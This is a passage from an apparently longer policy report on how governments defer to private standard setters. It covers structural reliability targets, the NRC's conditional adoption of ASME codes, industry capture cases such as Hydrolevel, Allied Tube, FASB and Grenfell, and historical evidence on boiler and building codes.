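### The targets in European and American codes

EN 1990, a European standard, sets out the basis of structural design for the other Eurocodes. ASCE 7, from the American Society of Civil Engineers, specifies the loads that American buildings must withstand. Both state how reliable a structure should be, depending on the consequences of failure.

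| Code and type of failure | Target β | Approximate chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| EN 1990, farm building | 3.3 | 1 in 2,000 |
| EN 1990, ordinary building | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| EN 1990, concert hall | 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 |
| ASCE 7, ordinary building, part that gives way gradually | 3.0 | 1 in 700 |
| ASCE 7, ordinary building, sudden failure that spreads | 4.0 | 1 in 30,000 |
| ASCE 7, ordinary building, collapse in an earthquake | None | 1 in 100 |

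ASCE 7 sets a much looser target for earthquakes, no more than a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years, or about 2 in 10,000 a year, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Are Target Performance Objectives Consistent with Recent Damage Observations?* For snow and other ordinary loads, the yearly target is about 3 in 100,000. The accepted risk that an earthquake will bring down a building is therefore about seven times the accepted risk that snow will break a single beam. Cost is a plausible reason, since making every building withstand a very rare earthquake is expensive.

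The European and American targets in the table aren't directly comparable, because β depends on the assumptions behind it and the committees made different assumptions. The higher European targets therefore don't necessarily mean that European buildings are much safer.

### What the designer sees

Few designers ever calculate β. The committee does that work in advance and gives them "load factors", which make the expected loads larger, and "resistance factors", which usually make the assumed strength smaller. For an ordinary American floor, the main rule is

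φ*R* ≥ 1.2*D* + 1.6*L*

where *D* is the "dead" load of the building itself, *L* is the "live" load of people and furniture, *R* is the beam's calculated strength and φ is the resistance factor. The live load has a larger factor because it is harder to predict.

Suppose a steel beam must carry a dead load of 50 and a live load of 40. The designer works out 1.2 × 50 + 1.6 × 40 = 124. For a steel beam in bending φ is 0.9, so the designer picks a beam from a catalogue with a calculated strength of at least 124 / 0.9, or about 138. The factors 1.2, 1.6 and 0.9 reflect the committee's decision about how often beams may fail, and the designer doesn't need to know how the committee reached it.

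A common Eurocode rule multiplies permanent loads by 1.35 and variable loads by 1.5, with no reduction for the strength of steel. The same beam would need a strength of 1.35 × 50 + 1.5 × 40 = 127.5, which is less than under the American rule, although the European target looks stricter. The codes also require designers to assume different loads, so this comparison doesn't settle which floor is safer. It does show that a published target provides little information about a structure without the rest of the code.

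Simple factors can't produce the same reliability in every design. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) calculates β for 810 combinations of materials, loads and types of failure. EN 1990 offers three ways to combine loads, and each country chooses one. The strictest gave an average β of 3.74, close to the target of 3.8, while the other two gave about 3.5. Even under the strictest, β ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which corresponds to failure probabilities from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 290,000.

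Köhler and colleagues could cut this spread by about half by using separate factors for wind, snow and the load from a building's occupants. The factor for snow would rise from 1.5 to 2.35, and the factor for permanent loads would fall from 1.35 to 1.19. They warn that the absolute values depend on their assumptions, and note that nobody has reported more failures in the countries that use the looser formulas. The spread is harder to dismiss, because it means that some owners pay for strength they don't need while others get less than the code is meant to provide.

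The American snow rules had a similar problem. ASCE 7 used to require designers to take the snow load expected at a site about once in 50 years and multiply it by 1.6. Researchers had derived the 1.6 from the average pattern at eight locations. It suited places such as Minneapolis, where heavy snow comes every winter and the worst year isn't much worse than a typical one. In Baltimore most winters are mild, but an occasional storm brings far more snow than usual, so 1.6 wasn't enough.

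For the 2022 edition, researchers calculated the snow load that would give a β of 3.0 at each of nearly 8,000 measuring stations. Baltimore's design load on the ground rose from 40 pounds per square foot (25 × 1.6) to 60, as STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* explains. For two sample metal buildings there, this added about 1% to the total cost. Changes were much smaller in most places.

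Local officials in Baltimore County, Denver and Portland had noticed the problem first and had already set higher snow loads than the national code required. They didn't have to wait for the committee because the national code set only a minimum. The new figures are still uncertain, because the target corresponds to about one failure in 30,000 years and many stations have less than 50 years of records.

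### Where the targets came from

The American targets date from the summer of 1979, when four researchers met at the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST. They calculated the reliability index, β, for beams, columns and walls that met the codes of the day. The average was about 3.0 for dead loads combined with live loads or snow, 2.5 when wind was included, and 1.75 when earthquakes were. The researchers then chose load factors that would reproduce roughly the same values, without asking the public how many collapses it would accept or comparing the value of lives with the cost of steel.

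Engineers call this calibration, and it bases the target on whatever earlier engineers had settled on by trial and error. A β of 3.0, used for snow, implies about 1 failure in 700, and 1.75, used for earthquakes, implies about 1 in 25. The researchers in 1979 carried this difference over from the old codes, without anyone deciding that an earthquake should be so much more likely than snow to break a beam.

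Calibration has a good technical defence. If the researchers' model makes old beams look safer than they are, it will do the same for new ones, and much of the error cancels out. The researchers therefore need to trust the model only to compare designs. The safety level of the old buildings is also some evidence of what the public will tolerate, since people had used them for decades without demanding stronger ones.

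This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most people did not know how likely their office was to collapse and so can't be said to have accepted the risk. Collapses are also so rare that a code could be several times too lax or too strict for decades before anyone noticed. The target also limits how much safety the code aims for. NIST describes designs that fail less often than the target as "needlessly expensive", but on Fischhoff's argument, experts have no special mandate to decide whether extra safety is worth its price.

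Still, structural engineers had experience to calibrate to. According to NIST, setting safety margins by judgment works as long as the technology is stable or changes slowly and engineers have time to learn from experience. Over the past century, structural engineers gradually lowered their safety factors as their calculations improved. They could do this because buildings are numerous and fairly alike, and because most failures destroy one building and leave others to learn from.

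The designers of a new type of reactor, or of an AI system with unprecedented abilities, lack that record. They have few accepted designs from which to derive a target, and few measurements of how much the loads and strengths vary. They can still write β = 3.8 into a standard, but the number would have no basis in experience. Because a committee in such a field can't derive a tolerable failure rate from past designs, it has to choose one openly or leave it unstated, which strengthens the case for letting elected officials make the choice.

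### How the nuclear regulator defers with conditions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on ASME's code for the vessels, pipes and valves in nuclear plants, but it doesn't accept all of it. Its regulation 10 CFR 50.55a incorporates named editions of the code by reference and lists conditions on their use.

NRC staff sit on ASME's committees alongside plant operators and manufacturers, and sometimes fail to persuade them. NRC's *Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers* (2026) explains that if the agency still has a significant concern about a provision, it attaches a condition when it adopts that edition of the code. Some conditions make the code stricter, while others relax it where research or experience shows that a provision is more cautious than necessary.

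The regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Codes and standards* contains many examples. The NRC largely barred plants from using the 1994 to 2005 versions of the code's rules for designing pipes to withstand earthquakes, and allowed later versions with conditions. It rejects an exception to a rule on inspectors' independence. For recent editions, it also requires qualified staff to check bolts for cracks and other flaws.

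ASME also publishes "code cases", which are alternatives to particular provisions. The NRC sorts them into those that plants may use freely, those they may use under conditions, and those it has not approved. It recently used a quicker process, a "direct final rule" that skips some of the usual steps, to approve a batch of uncontroversial code cases without conditions from January 2026 (NRC, 2026).

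The commissioners decided in 1999 that the agency must identify and justify each part of a standard that it doesn't adopt. Like the 1995 law that tells agencies to prefer consensus standards, this requirement puts some pressure on staff to accept ASME's text. But it also produces a public record of where the regulator and the profession disagree, and why. OSHA had no such record when it copied the hygienists' limits in bulk.

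ASME issues a new edition of the boiler code every two years, and the NRC's careful review takes time. The NRC adopted the 2021 edition in August 2024 and proposed in February 2026 to adopt the 2023 edition, but as of July 2026 the 2021 edition was still the latest in the regulation. The delay can reduce safety and cost money. The agency estimates that adopting the 2023 edition and the newer code cases would save it and the industry about $10 million in total. The NRC can review the code this carefully only because its engineers have the expertise to argue technical points with ASME's. A smaller agency would probably have to accept or reject the code as a whole.

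The NRC now plans to rely less on fixed criteria. In July 2026 it proposed to let companies suggest alternatives to many of its numerical limits, such as those on temperature and pressure, if they support them with a risk analysis. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, who wants to remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". There is a reasonable case for this, because some of the old limits suit only older reactor designs. But it is harder to judge a company's own risk analysis than to check a temperature against a limit, and Nieh acknowledged that success would depend partly on his staff's skills.

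On the same day, the agency proposed to drop its rule that plants keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" and to rely instead on explicit dose limits and thresholds. Power Magazine reports that officials think the old rule led to excessive caution at very low doses. As with the benzene limit, a plant already below the limit would have less reason to go lower. The regulator would also decide for itself what dose is acceptable, whereas the old rule left much of that decision to radiation specialists at each plant.

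### The engineer's seal and the industrial exemption

Each American state has a board that licenses the professional engineers who seal drawings. Applicants usually need an accredited degree, about four years of supervised experience and passing scores on two exams. Once licensed, they may seal only drawings that they prepared or closely supervised.

The client pays the engineer, but the profession's code of ethics requires engineers to put public safety first. If a client overrules them in a way that endangers people, they must notify the client and any other appropriate authority. Building officials have more reason to trust an engineer's seal if the engineer has duties to people other than the client.

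In 1978 William LeMessurier, the structural engineer of the new 59-storey Citicorp tower in New York, concluded that diagonal winds might bring it down. The city's code required calculations only for winds perpendicular to the building's faces, and the contractor had bolted joints that the original design required to be welded. LeMessurier told the owner and the city, and welders strengthened the joints at night. Later research has questioned how great the danger was, but he acted on what he believed at the time, even though the building met the letter of the code. The duty to the public still had limits, because the people who lived and worked nearby did not learn the full story until 1995.

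Most American engineers have no licence. Nearly every state has some form of "industrial exemption", which lets companies use unlicensed engineers for work on their own products or facilities. Engineers who design cars, aircraft and washing machines therefore rarely put a professional seal on their work. Most software engineers don't either, and a later section covers the attempt to license them.

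There is a sensible argument for the exemption. A manufacturer can build a prototype and test it until it breaks, whereas structural engineers must rely mostly on calculation because each large building is different. Manufacturers are also liable for defective products, and federal agencies check some of the most dangerous ones. But an unlicensed engineer who thinks a design is unsafe has less protection against a manager who disagrees, because the company can go ahead without the engineer's signature.

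The exemption came under scrutiny in Massachusetts, the state where the boiler rules began. In September 2018, a crew north of Boston was replacing an old gas main. The gas company's plans did not account for the sensors on the old pipe that controlled pressure in the local network. When the crew shut the pipe off, the sensors registered a fall in pressure, and the control equipment forced far too much gas into people's homes. The fires and explosions killed one person and injured more than 20. No licensed engineer had sealed the plans, because the state exempted public utilities. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates pipeline accidents, recommended that Massachusetts end the exemption, and the state did so for gas work by the end of the year. Requiring a seal would have made a qualified person take responsibility for the plans before the crew started digging, though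 it might not have prevented the accident, since licensed engineers had sealed the drawings for the Kansas City walkways.

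## When do standard setters end up serving the firms they govern?

A standard setter needs people who know the industry, and most of those people work in it or used to. This leaves the standard setter open to capture, in which a standard setter or regulator is steered toward the interests of those it governs.

Standard setters usually come to serve the firms they govern without being bribed. A manufacturer can pay for an engineer to sit on a code committee, which a tenants' group usually can't afford. (Critics say companies have the same advantage on the committee writing the EU's AI standards, which a later section covers.) The manufacturer may also donate to the standard setter, hold the only test data on its own products, and be a likely future employer of the people who write the rules. If it still loses the vote, it can ask politicians to pressure the standard setter. And if the standard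 requires an outside check, the manufacturer often chooses and pays the checker.

None of this proves capture, because a committee that agrees with the industry may be right. The best evidence comes from lawsuits and public inquiries, which have forced people to hand over their letters and testify about what they did.

### A question about the boiler code

A heating boiler can explode if it runs low on water, so ASME's code requires a device that cuts off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades when Hydrolevel began selling one with a short time delay. The delay stopped the fuel from switching on and off whenever the water sloshed. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important M&M customer, a gas company in Brooklyn.

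The U.S. Supreme Court described what M&M did next in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982). John James, an M&M vice president, was also vice-chair of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chair, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer, and planned to ask ASME whether the code allowed a time delay. James and Hardin drafted the question together. As usual, ASME's staff forwarded it to the subcommittee's chair, so Hardin also wrote the answer. His answer, sent on ASME's letterhead, implied that devices with a delay were unsafe. M&M's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

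The answer was wrong because, as an appeals court later pointed out, a device with a delay is safe if it sits high enough to cut off the fuel before the water falls to the danger level. When Hydrolevel complained, ASME conceded that the code did not prohibit delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of its earlier letter and added a warning that James had suggested. ASME later investigated and cleared everyone, without discovering that James had helped write the question. His role came out in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued, but it had sold its assets for salvage before the trial began.

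ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Supreme Court held ASME liable, by six votes to three, because Hardin had appeared to speak for the society. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a reason not to find out what its volunteers were doing. Justice Lewis Powell replied in dissent that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed a non-profit to crippling damages.

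The case cost ASME $4.75 million, according to Texas A&M University's *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp*, a case study for engineering students. ASME then raised the minimum number of reviewers for each interpretation from two to five, started publishing its interpretations, and made volunteers sign a conflict-of-interest pledge. These reforms support Blackmun's prediction that liability would make standard setters more careful.

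### Packing a meeting

M&M needed only two people on a subcommittee. The steel industry needed 230, because it had to win an open vote.

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) writes the electrical code that most American states and cities adopt. In 1980 the code allowed steel pipes for carrying wires through buildings, and the company Indian Head wanted it to allow plastic ones too. An expert panel approved the change, leaving only a vote by NFPA members at the annual meeting. OpenJurist's *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*, the appeals court's opinion, describes how steel companies met that January and agreed to bring as many voters as they could.

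The steel group recruited 230 new NFPA members and paid over $100,000 for their fees and expenses. The largest producer, Allied Tube, brought 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. None of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, and without the recruits it would have passed by 390 to about 164. NFPA's board rejected an appeal on the ground that the steel group had got around the rules without breaking them.

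Allied's safety concerns may have been valid. There was some scientific evidence that burning plastic pipes could give off toxic fumes in tall buildings, and the jury found that Allied partly believed its product was safer. The jury still found Allied liable for subverting the process and awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples.

Allied argued that it had been lobbying the governments that adopt the code, which antitrust law permits. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). It held that NFPA was not a legislature, because no government had given it official authority and some of its voters stood to profit from the result. It also held that following a standard setter's rules is not enough unless those rules contain real safeguards against biased members. But the damages covered only the harm the code itself did in the marketplace,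 and the Court did not decide whether Allied would also have been liable for harm caused by governments adopting the code as law. A company may therefore face the least legal risk when governments have made a private standard law.

### The home builders' reserved seats

The International Code Council (ICC) publishes model building codes that most American states adopt in some form. In 2002 it signed an agreement that let the National Association of Home Builders nominate a third of the voting members of the committees that develop the code for houses. In return, the association promised to support the code's adoption by governments. In 2011 the ICC extended the arrangement to its energy code.

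The New York Times made the agreement widely known in 2019 with *Secret Deal Helped Housing Industry Stop Tougher Rules on Climate Change*. The ICC said that everybody involved in the codes already knew about the agreement, but it had never published the text. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, had gained access to it through open-records requests to ICC board members who worked for state and local governments. The group would have had no such right if the board had consisted of private citizens.

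The builders held four of the committee's 11 votes. A proposal needed six votes to pass, so one that the builders opposed needed support from six of the other seven members. Government officials had the final say on the code, but they needed a two-thirds majority to revive a proposal the committee had rejected.

Progress on energy efficiency slowed after 2011. According to Green Building Advisor's *Critics Claim Agreement Helps Homebuilding Industry Block Tougher Energy Codes*, the 2009 and 2012 codes together cut homeowners' energy costs by 32% from a 2006 baseline, while the 2015 code saved less than 1% more and the 2018 code less than 2%. A builders' newsletter reported in 2015 that only 6% of the proposals builders opposed had survived the committee hearings intact.

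The timing doesn't prove that the agreement caused the slowdown, since the cheapest improvements usually come first. Builders also had a legitimate argument that stricter rules make houses less affordable. But the vote on the next energy code suggests that there were still improvements to make. In 2019 cities and environmental groups organised officials to vote, and those officials passed changes that would make buildings at least 10% more efficient, including 20 proposals that had lost at two earlier hearings.

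The builders appealed. NAHB (2020) reported that the ICC's board let the 20 proposals stand but sided with the builders on two other changes, which would have prepared new homes for electric cars and appliances. In March 2021 the board ended the officials' direct vote on the energy code and gave that decision to a committee on which governments have only some of the seats (S&P Global, 2021). Officials kept their vote on the other codes. But NAHB's *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026) describes a new "three strikes rule", under which a proposal that loses at two committee hearings and a public comment hearing never reaches the final vote. The builders supported the rule because of what had happened in 2019.

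The ICC argues that energy efficiency is a technical subject that needs longer debate than a mass vote allows. This argument has some merit, because the cities, like the steel companies, won partly by turnout, although their voters had no financial stake in the outcome. The International Code Council (2021) also told Congress that its new procedures would stop any one interest from dominating, but admitted that it had never analysed how the make-up of its committees affected the energy code. It listed similar agreements with other groups, including one that lets the gas industry propose half of the committee for the fuel gas code.

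The energy code still faces industry pressure under the new committee. Five organisations, including the American Gas Association, filed nine appeals over the 2024 edition, according to the International Code Council's *Appeals Board Report to ICC Board of Directors* (2024). NAHB (2024) has encouraged its members to apply to join the committees for the 2027 edition.

### When politicians threaten the standard setter

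Firms may be able to intimidate a standard setter even if they can't control it from inside. FASB has no seats reserved for industry, yet it has backed down twice on major questions.

In the early 1990s American companies paid many of their managers partly in stock options, which let the managers buy company shares later at a fixed price. If a company granted options worth $10 million, it usually recorded no cost. In 1993 FASB proposed that companies deduct the value of the options from their profits. Technology companies objected that this would hurt start-ups and that nobody could value the options accurately. In May 1994 the Senate urged FASB to drop the plan, by 88 votes to 9. Senator Joseph Lieberman then introduced a bill to make the SEC vote on every FASB standard, which would have taken away much of the board's independence.

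FASB retreated that December. Its final standard, issued in 1995, let companies disclose the cost of stock options in a footnote instead of deducting it from their profits. FASB wrote in the standard that the dispute had threatened the future of private standard setting. Arthur Levitt, then chair of the SEC, had advised FASB to back down and later called this his biggest mistake in the job. FASB did not require companies to deduct the cost until 2004, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The House of Representatives voted to weaken that rule too, but the Senate did not take up the bill.

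The other retreat concerned "fair value", which means valuing an asset at the price it would fetch today rather than what it cost. When the market for mortgage securities collapsed in 2008, fair value forced banks to report large losses. In October European governments threatened to change the rules for their own banks. The IASB responded within days, without its usual public consultation, by letting companies stop using fair value for some assets and backdate the change to July. Deutsche Bank used the change to avoid about €845 million of write-downs and reported a profit for the quarter.

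On 12 March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chair, Robert Herz, that Congress would act if he didn't. FASB published proposals five days later, allowed about two weeks for comments, and voted on 2 April. The changes gave banks more freedom to value assets using their own estimates when markets were inactive, and let them keep part of their losses on some securities out of their reported profits. Two of the five board members voted against the second change.

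The banks' case had some merit, since the price in a market with almost no buyers may be a poor guide to what an asset will eventually pay. An SEC staff study had found that fair value accounting did not cause the bank failures of 2008, but it had also recommended clearer guidance. The speed of the change is better evidence of political pressure than its content, since FASB took three weeks over it and ten years over its lease standard. FASB's funding from a compulsory fee did not protect it from a threat by Congress.

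### Do members' backgrounds affect their decisions?

Most evidence of capture comes from individual scandals, which people notice because they are unusual. Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, looked for a pattern across 149 draft standards that FASB issued from 1973 to 2007. They collected data on the careers and political donations of all 39 people who had served on the board, and similar data on 41 SEC commissioners.

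To judge the drafts, they used 908 letters that the largest audit firms had sent to FASB. They looked for complaints that a draft would make accounts less reliable, or statements that it would make them more relevant to investors. The earlier such a comment appeared, the higher the score. A 1,000-word letter with its first complaint about reliability at word 100 scored 0.9, and one with no such complaint scored zero.

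When more of FASB's members had worked in investment banking or investment management, auditors tended to see its draft standards as more relevant and less reliable. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of such members raised the scores for greater relevance and lost reliability by roughly three-quarters of their averages. The average score for lost reliability was only 0.07, because most of the auditors' letters never raised the issue. The pattern is partly explained by these members' preference for fair value, which uses current information but often depends on estimates. Experience as an auditor had no clear effect. Democrats on the board seemed to favour reliability, but this result disappeared once the analysis included members' careers.

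Allen and Ramanna checked their results by removing each FASB member in turn, and by having two assistants who did not know the study's purpose grade the drafts. The main finding held, but it depends on very few people. FASB had no members from finance until the 1990s, and by 2007 it had two, out of seven members. Finance was also growing in the wider economy at the time. The researchers therefore can't tell whether these members followed their own convictions or whether the financial industry had influenced who was appointed.

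Chakravarthy (2014), in *The Ideological Homogenization of the FASB*, offers another explanation. At the time, organisations representing auditors, companies and investors chose the trustees who appointed FASB's members. The paper compares 762 votes by members with the positions of the organisations behind them. Members appointed after 1985, when FASB had finished writing down its basic concepts, voted less like those organisations and more like one another. In 149 votes on standards involving fair value, all but one of the dissenters wanted the standards to go further.

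If that is right, FASB became less dependent on its sponsors but more attached to one theory of accounting. Such an attachment can also lead a board to ignore the people it is meant to serve, though it isn't capture by firms. The trustees choose members in private, so the paper can't show that they selected for this view, and it doesn't rule out the influence of finance. Some users of accounts have complained about the opposite tendency. Thomson Reuters' *Group Says Accounting Standard-Setter Is Ignoring Investor Views* reports criticism that FASB spent years on "simplification", and that its parent foundation had let it take over reviews of its own finished standards.

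### Clients who choose and pay their assessor

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. From the 1970s, American regulators built these ratings into their rules, so that a bank or stockbroker could hold less capital against highly rated bonds. Regulators were deferring to the judgment of a few companies, mainly Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Around the same time, the agencies began charging borrowers for ratings instead of investors.

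This caused few obvious problems with ordinary company bonds, because there were thousands of borrowers and an agency could annoy one without losing much business. In the 2000s, however, a small number of banks began bundling home loans into complex securities and needed top ratings to sell them. A bank could ask several agencies what rating they would probably give, then hire the most generous. It could also adjust the bundle until it just passed the agency's test.

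The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating to an average of 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of them. Honest error explains some of this, since the rating agencies' models, like those of many banks, underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. But an agency that corrected its model before its rivals would have lost business to them. Standard & Poor's later paid about $1.4 billion, and Moody's about $860 million, to settle claims by American authorities over their ratings.

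### Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a kitchen fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. Builders had recently covered the tower with aluminium panels that had a core of polyethylene, a flammable plastic. In its final report, in September 2024, the public inquiry blamed "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation. It also criticised the bodies that were supposed to check their products.

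The Building Research Establishment (BRE) was a government laboratory until ministers privatised it in 1997. According to The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post-privatisation failings*, BRE drafted changes to the official fire safety guidance and advised civil servants on how to interpret it. It had also developed the main large-scale fire test for cladding, and for many years was the only organisation in Britain that could carry it out. Manufacturers paid BRE to test products that depended on the guidance it helped to write.

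In 2014 Celotex, which made most of the insulation later used on Grenfell Tower, had the Building Research Establishment (BRE) test a wall containing its product. The wall also contained fire-resistant boards, placed where they would most help it pass. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that BRE was complicit in this and that its test report left out the boards. Celotex then advertised the insulation as suitable for tall buildings.

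The British Board of Agrément, a private body that certifies building products, issued a misleading certificate for the cladding panels used on Grenfell Tower. The manufacturer, Arconic, withheld test results showing how badly one version of the panels burned. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the certifier had not managed the conflict between attracting customers and investigating them rigorously. Arconic's control of information made the problem worse, because even a stricter certifier would have had to know which results to ask for.

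The government itself knew of the danger. Panels of this type burned violently in a test it commissioned in 2001, but officials neither published the results nor tightened the guidance. The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would also test and certify products. In 2025 ministers accepted a single regulator but refused to let it test and certify products, because it would then be overseeing its own work.

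### Industry knowledge, and capture of public agencies

The usual defence of industry members is that nobody else knows enough to write the rules. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) argues that people with a stake in a standard can ethically and valuably help write it, as long as they disclose their interests, act in good faith and sit on a balanced committee. Self-interest can even be useful. Steel companies had good reason to look for dangers in plastic pipes, and plastic companies wanted to check whether the steel companies were exaggerating.

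Deferring to a standards body works when the firms' interests conflict, but much less well when they all want the same thing. No home builder gains from stricter insulation rules that raise every builder's costs, and no rating agency was going to demand tougher ratings for all. On those questions, a committee needs members who represent the people bearing the risk and who have the time and money to take part.

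Replacing the committee with a government agency doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded that the plant's operator had captured its regulators, who let it put off safety improvements. The main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In the United States, a government inspector general reported in 2010 that federal offshore oil inspectors in Louisiana had accepted meals and sports tickets from companies they inspected.

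Agencies do have some advantages. In the United States, for example, people can usually request an agency's records and challenge its rules in court. But these rights help only if somebody has the money and motivation to use them, and companies often have more of both.

### What each safeguard can prevent

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced voting | One interest outvotes the rest | Did not stop the boiler letter, which never went to a vote |
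| Compulsory fees | Donors threaten to stop paying | Removed FASB's need for donations, but Congress still forced a retreat in 2009 |
| Full-time members | Members serve their current employer | Ends the direct conflict, but past careers may still matter |
| Antitrust liability | Firms use a standard to exclude a competitor | Led ASME to reform its procedures |
| Public override | A private body adopts a rule that harms the public | Strengthened the energy code in 2019, but weakened the stock option rule in 1994 |

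Antitrust liability has the clearest record, but it mainly protects competitors. Hydrolevel and Indian Head could sue because they had lost sales. If every firm in an industry agrees on a lax safety standard, there may be no excluded competitor to sue, and anyone hurt later would have to rely on other laws. Congress also reduced the penalty for standard setters in 2004, partly meeting Justice Powell's objection. A standard setter that notifies the government of its activities now usually pays only actual damages, although firms that misuse it can still owe three times as much.

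A government override of a standard setter can also serve the firms, depending on who asks for it. The companies that opposed FASB's stock option rule had far more influence in the Senate than the investors the rule would have informed. An override is probably safer when officials must explain it publicly, as the NRC does when it rejects part of the boiler code, than when politicians can threaten the standard setter.

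None of these five safeguards stops clients from choosing a lenient assessor. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from ending the factories' choice of auditor.

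The US Senate voted for a similar reform of credit ratings in 2010. Under its plan, a board would have assigned an agency to rate each new mortgage security or similar product. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the banks that create these securities still choose who rates them.

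## Does deferring to private standards reduce harm?

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing two similar places that face the same danger, one where the government adopts a private standard and one where officials write their own. Such a study would test deference in the same way that the Gujarat researchers tested new audit rules, by comparing pollution at plants with and without them. Researchers have instead measured whether particular standards and inspections work, and the most useful evidence comes from studies of boilers, houses and audits.

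### Boiler explosions before and after the code

*A Century as a Jurisdiction*, Cook's history of California's boiler rules, reports that in the early 1900s, 300 to 400 boilers exploded in the United States each year, killing 400 to 500 people. ACHR News' *Report cites causes of boiler accidents* gives much lower figures for boilers and other pressure vessels in later years, with nine deaths in 1998 and 21 in 1999. Most states made ASME's code law between those periods, so its supporters can point to a roughly 95% fall in deaths.

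Much else changed over the same period. Steel replaced wrought iron, and electric motors replaced many factory steam engines. Welding replaced riveted seams, which sometimes hid cracks from inspectors. Insurers had been inspecting boilers for decades before the code existed. Cook reports that by 1920 one company, Hartford Steam Boiler, had made 3.8 million internal inspections and found about 600,000 dangerous defects. Owners who wanted insurance had a reason to fix defects whatever the law required.

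The trend before the code is also hard to interpret. Hartford counted 259 deaths in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, so the toll had risen by the early 1900s. But the number of boilers was growing, and typical steam pressures rose from 30 to 80 pounds per square inch between 1850 and 1890, according to ASME. Without a good count of boilers in use, nobody can say whether the average boiler was getting safer.

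Bulk Transporter's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Post Increase* reported that investigators blamed faulty design or fabrication for only one of the roughly 14 deaths in 2000. Most accidents came from operator error or poor maintenance. This pattern is consistent with the code having made boilers sound, but also with better steel having done so without the code.

States adopted boiler laws at very different times, but no one appears to have compared accident rates in early and late states. California's law took effect in 1917, while South Carolina passed one only in 2005, after 30 years of attempts (Tanner, in *South Carolina's Boiler Law*). A comparison would be difficult now, partly because manufacturers sold boilers across state lines, so South Carolina probably got some of the benefit of its neighbours' laws. The accident records are also poor. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure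 Vessel Inspectors' annual accident report left out accidents in places such as schools and restaurants, and in 2005 the board stopped publishing it and switched to counting violations (National Board *BULLETIN*).

### Two steamboat laws

Better evidence comes from an earlier period, although Congress rather than a private body wrote the rules. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimated the rate of steamboat boiler explosions on America's western rivers from 1825 to 1860, per million miles travelled by passengers and crew.

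Congress passed steamboat safety laws in 1838 and 1852. The 1838 law required inspections twice a year but didn't say what inspectors should check. Boat owners paid the inspector $5 a visit, which was the inspector's only income from the job, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. Under the 1852 law, the government paid the inspectors. They had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the boiler's working pressure. The law also required safety valves and let inspectors license engineers.

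The explosion rate fell by 80% before the 1852 law, from an average of about 0.044 in 1825–29 to 0.009 in 1847–51. Langlois and colleagues credit this decline mainly to many small improvements by builders and crews. The 1838 law had no measurable effect. After the 1852 law, the rate dropped well below its earlier trend. In 1853 it was 0.0022, 77% lower than the roughly 0.0095 that the earlier trend would have given. By 1860 the gap had narrowed to 42%, because the trend was still falling.

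This is a before-and-after study with no unregulated rivers for comparison, and it has only eight full years of data under the second law. Better pumps, which kept water flowing to the boiler while a boat was docked, had also spread shortly before 1852. The researchers checked for a similar drop starting in 1848 or 1850 and found none, which makes it more likely that the law was responsible.

### Florida houses and the statewide code

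In 1992 Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes in Florida and put 11 insurers out of business. The state responded with the 2001 Florida Building Code, which adapted a private model code and replaced varying local rules. Owners of existing homes did not have to upgrade them, so the same later storms hit houses built before and after the code.

*Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) analyzed ten years of insurance claims and found that Florida's statewide code reduced wind losses by up to 72%. *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*, from The Journalist's Resource, describes an earlier version of the study, which put the reduction at 47% to 72%. The data covered about one in eight Florida homes and 18 storms from 2001 to 2010, and the researchers allowed for wind speed and duration.

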